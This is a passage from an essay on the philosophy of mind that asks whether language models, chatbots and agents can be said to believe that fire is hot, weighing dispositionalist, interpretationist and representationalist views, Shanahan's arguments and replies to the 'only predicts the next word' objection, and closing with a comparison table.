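In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not meet these conditions in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he thought models were stable enough about widely shared facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, for belief\* to apply. "Fire is hot" is surely such a fact.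 The models he tested are now old, and in Smolin and Wilder's more recent experiments the most capable models were also the most consistent.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires makes good sense of its behaviour. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour people can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

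This seems to count too many things as believers. We can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants the temperature to be 20 degrees. *AI Wellbeing* discusses the same problem for thermometers and gives Dennett's reply that attributing beliefs and desires to a system counts only if doing so explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it, and saying that it also has beliefs explains nothing more about what it does.

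If we suppose that a chatbot believes fire is hot and aims to be helpful, we can make usable predictions of what it will say about stoves, burns and oven gloves, even in answer to new questions. No simple rule covers these answers, and nobody can work them out by reading the model's weights.

Agents built on language models give interpretationists more behaviour to interpret. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town whose characters ran on GPT-3.5. The program recorded each character's observations as English sentences in a file, retrieved the relevant ones and had the model plan from them. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. This behaviour would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. *AI Wellbeing* argues that such agents have beliefs on almost every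 major theory, including Fodor's, because the sentences in the file have meanings and help cause what the agent does.

This argument works best for particular observations. If a character's file contains "the stove in the café is hot", that sentence is a good candidate for a stored belief. But nobody needs to add "fire is hot" to the file, because the language model that reads it already supplies such facts. Researchers still have to study the model or the behaviour it produces to find out whether the agent believes that fire is hot.

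Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together, so they also need to know what an agent wants. Goldstein and Levinstein see three difficulties: users set the agent's goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training, instructions and requests may give an agent conflicting goals. The first seems the least serious, since an employee who carries out someone else's plan still has beliefs about how to do it. A memory file like those in Smallville helps with the second. Conflicting goals are a deeper problem, because they make it harder to tell which combination of belief and desire explains an action. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions from one inferred degree of belief, but their prompts largely fixed what the model should aim for.

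### Systems that can check the world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a bare model has no beliefs. Knowing that "hot" is likely to follow "Fire is" differs from knowing that fire is hot. A model can predict equally well that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. An encyclopedia also contains facts, but people who say that Wikipedia knows something don't mean it literally. For Shanahan, a believer must be able to compare what it says with the world and change its mind when the two disagree.

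He also claimed that a bare model's mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. The experiments with truth directions suggest this claim is too strong. But a model whose activations separate true statements from false ones still has no way to find out whether a particular stove is hot.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he is asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without caveats, not what belief ultimately is. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he thinks a chatbot is "just" a next-word predictor and so could never have beliefs. In his view, the word applies most naturally to creatures that act, find things out and adjust what they say. For example, a person who is asked whether a pot is full can walk over and look.

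He describes a series of systems for which the word becomes steadily more suitable. The question "Is the stove in my kitchen hot?" shows how they differ:

1. A bare model can only give probabilities for the words that might follow.
2. A simple chatbot can explain how to tell, but has no access to the kitchen.
3. A chatbot that accepts images can look for a glowing ring in a photograph.
4. A system with tools could read a thermometer connected to the internet.
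5. A robot could go to the kitchen and measure the temperature itself.

Whether a language model with a camera or a robot body counts as a believer depends on how the parts work together. An image model may output "dog" because it has detected a kennel rather than a dog. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, the language model suggested useful actions, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate which were possible. The robot could therefore respond to its surroundings without the language model learning from them.

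Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who can act only by producing text, and they see no reason to deny that this person has beliefs. One might use this example to object that Shanahan asks for too much. It shows that producing text can be enough action for a believer, but the person could still feel warmth and see the room, so it is weaker evidence that a believer needs no contact with the world. Agents that search the web or run code now have some such contact, though most of what they can check is other text and the behaviour of computers.

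### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people think the way language models work makes talk of belief unnecessary. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two forms of this argument, one based on models' mistakes and the other on how they produce text.

A model's wrong answer about fire counts against its believing that fire is hot only if lacking the belief explains the answer better than something else does. The argument from mistakes is that a model with an ability or belief would not fail on simple variations of a task, but some failures have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, which hide the individual letters. People make systematic mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say "two" without noticing that the ark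 was Noah's.

The other argument is that predicting the next word, or multiplying matrices, fully explains a model's behaviour, leaving nothing for beliefs to explain. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this works only if that explanation competes with one that uses beliefs, and is better.

Explaining a model's output as next-word prediction often does not rule out explaining it by belief. Neurons can explain why someone pulls her hand away from a flame, and most people still accept that she believed it would burn her. Next-word prediction also covers a very wide range of tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction and a logical inference. Similarly, a model might predict text about fire well partly because it represents what fire does. Goldstein and Levinstein use this point against the description of language models as "stochastic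 parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021.

The explanation without beliefs is simpler but less informative. It fits whatever the model writes, so it can't be used to predict whether the model will warn a child about a stove. The hypothesis that the model believes fire is hot does predict a warning, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

Debunking arguments can still succeed when they are more specific. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of feelings may fully explain why a chatbot says it feels something, so "I feel the heat of the fire" is poor evidence of experience. A specific argument could also undermine the claim that a model believes fire is hot, if researchers showed that each of its answers about fire came from a separate association. The failures of some knowledge edits might suggest this.

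Another version of the argument is that models have the wrong history for understanding, because nobody trained them by sharing thoughts with them. Its defenders have not established either of the claims it depends on: that understanding requires such a history, and that predicting text and learning from human feedback are no substitute for it.

### The modest case for belief

Rebutting these arguments removes some reasons to deny that models have beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that they do. Grzankowski and colleagues start by treating people's readiness to describe chatbots in mental terms as evidence about what those terms mean. They argue that one may ascribe a mental state to a model if the model satisfies a plausible, undemanding account of that state. Belief, desire and knowledge have such accounts, while conscious experience probably does not.

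People's readiness to treat language models as believers is weak evidence by itself that the models have beliefs, since even ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, fooled some users. Relying on a merely plausible theory of belief is also a problem. If Fodor's theory is false, it is unclear why satisfying it should make a model a believer. And if "belief" just means whatever satisfies Fodor's conditions, it is trivially true that a model satisfying them has beliefs.

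Grzankowski and colleagues reply that Fodor's conditions may describe a real and simple kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief", even if human belief involves more. This reply depends on F-beliefs having enough in common to be worth grouping together. The term would be more than a label for Fodor's conditions if finding an F-belief in a new system let researchers predict how that system would reason and act.

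### Choosing a word

Writers can use the ordinary word "belief", a marked term, or a description of stored information and behaviour.

The plain word "belief" is short and connects a model's statements with its later inferences and actions. It also makes clear that the model can be mistaken. Shanahan himself accepts it as a loose way of speaking about chatbots. But the word leaves unclear whether the model has any experiences, how stable its answers are, and whether the belief belongs to the model or to a character it is playing.

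Writers use marked terms such as "belief\*", "F-belief" and "quasi-belief" to signal that some part of human belief may be missing. These terms are useful only if the writer says which part, because a model can fit one term without fitting another. A model could answer every question about fire correctly through thousands of separate associations, and so believe\* that fire is hot without having one internal state that counts as an F-belief. People also easily drop the mark in ordinary speech. If someone moves a patient's pills and a nursing robot goes to the old drawer, people will naturally say that it "thinks" the pills are there. Schwitzgebel expects that this use will eventually seem literal.

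The most cautious option is to say that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" the information that fire is hot, as Shanahan suggests, and that it tends to give certain answers. This claims nothing about a mind. But a model also stores the information that, in a particular witch's story, fire is cold. The word "stores" applies equally to this and to the information the model relies on when it gives advice about burns, and people most often want "belief" to mark the difference between the two.

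It therefore makes sense to say that a bare model's weights contain information, and to say that a chatbot or agent has beliefs only after stating which conditions for belief it meets. The table gives the verdicts on "fire is hot" that the evidence best supports.

| View | What the belief requires | Bare model | Chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An internal state that means fire is hot and guides inference and action | Has a candidate state, but no actions for it to guide | Plausibly yes, if the state guides behaviour reliably across prompts |
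| Narrow dispositionalism | Speaking, reasoning and acting as if fire is hot | No, since it only returns probabilities | Probably yes for a capable system, which would also have belief\* |
| Dispositionalism with experience | The same pattern, plus experiences such as surprise at a cold flame | No | An in-between case at best, unless it is conscious |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that the belief explains better than a simpler description does | No, since there is too little behaviour to interpret | Yes, where its goals are clear enough |
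| Shanahan's view of the word | A life of acting, finding things out and adjusting what one says | The word is misleading | Loosely for a chatbot, and with fewer caveats for an agent that can check the world |
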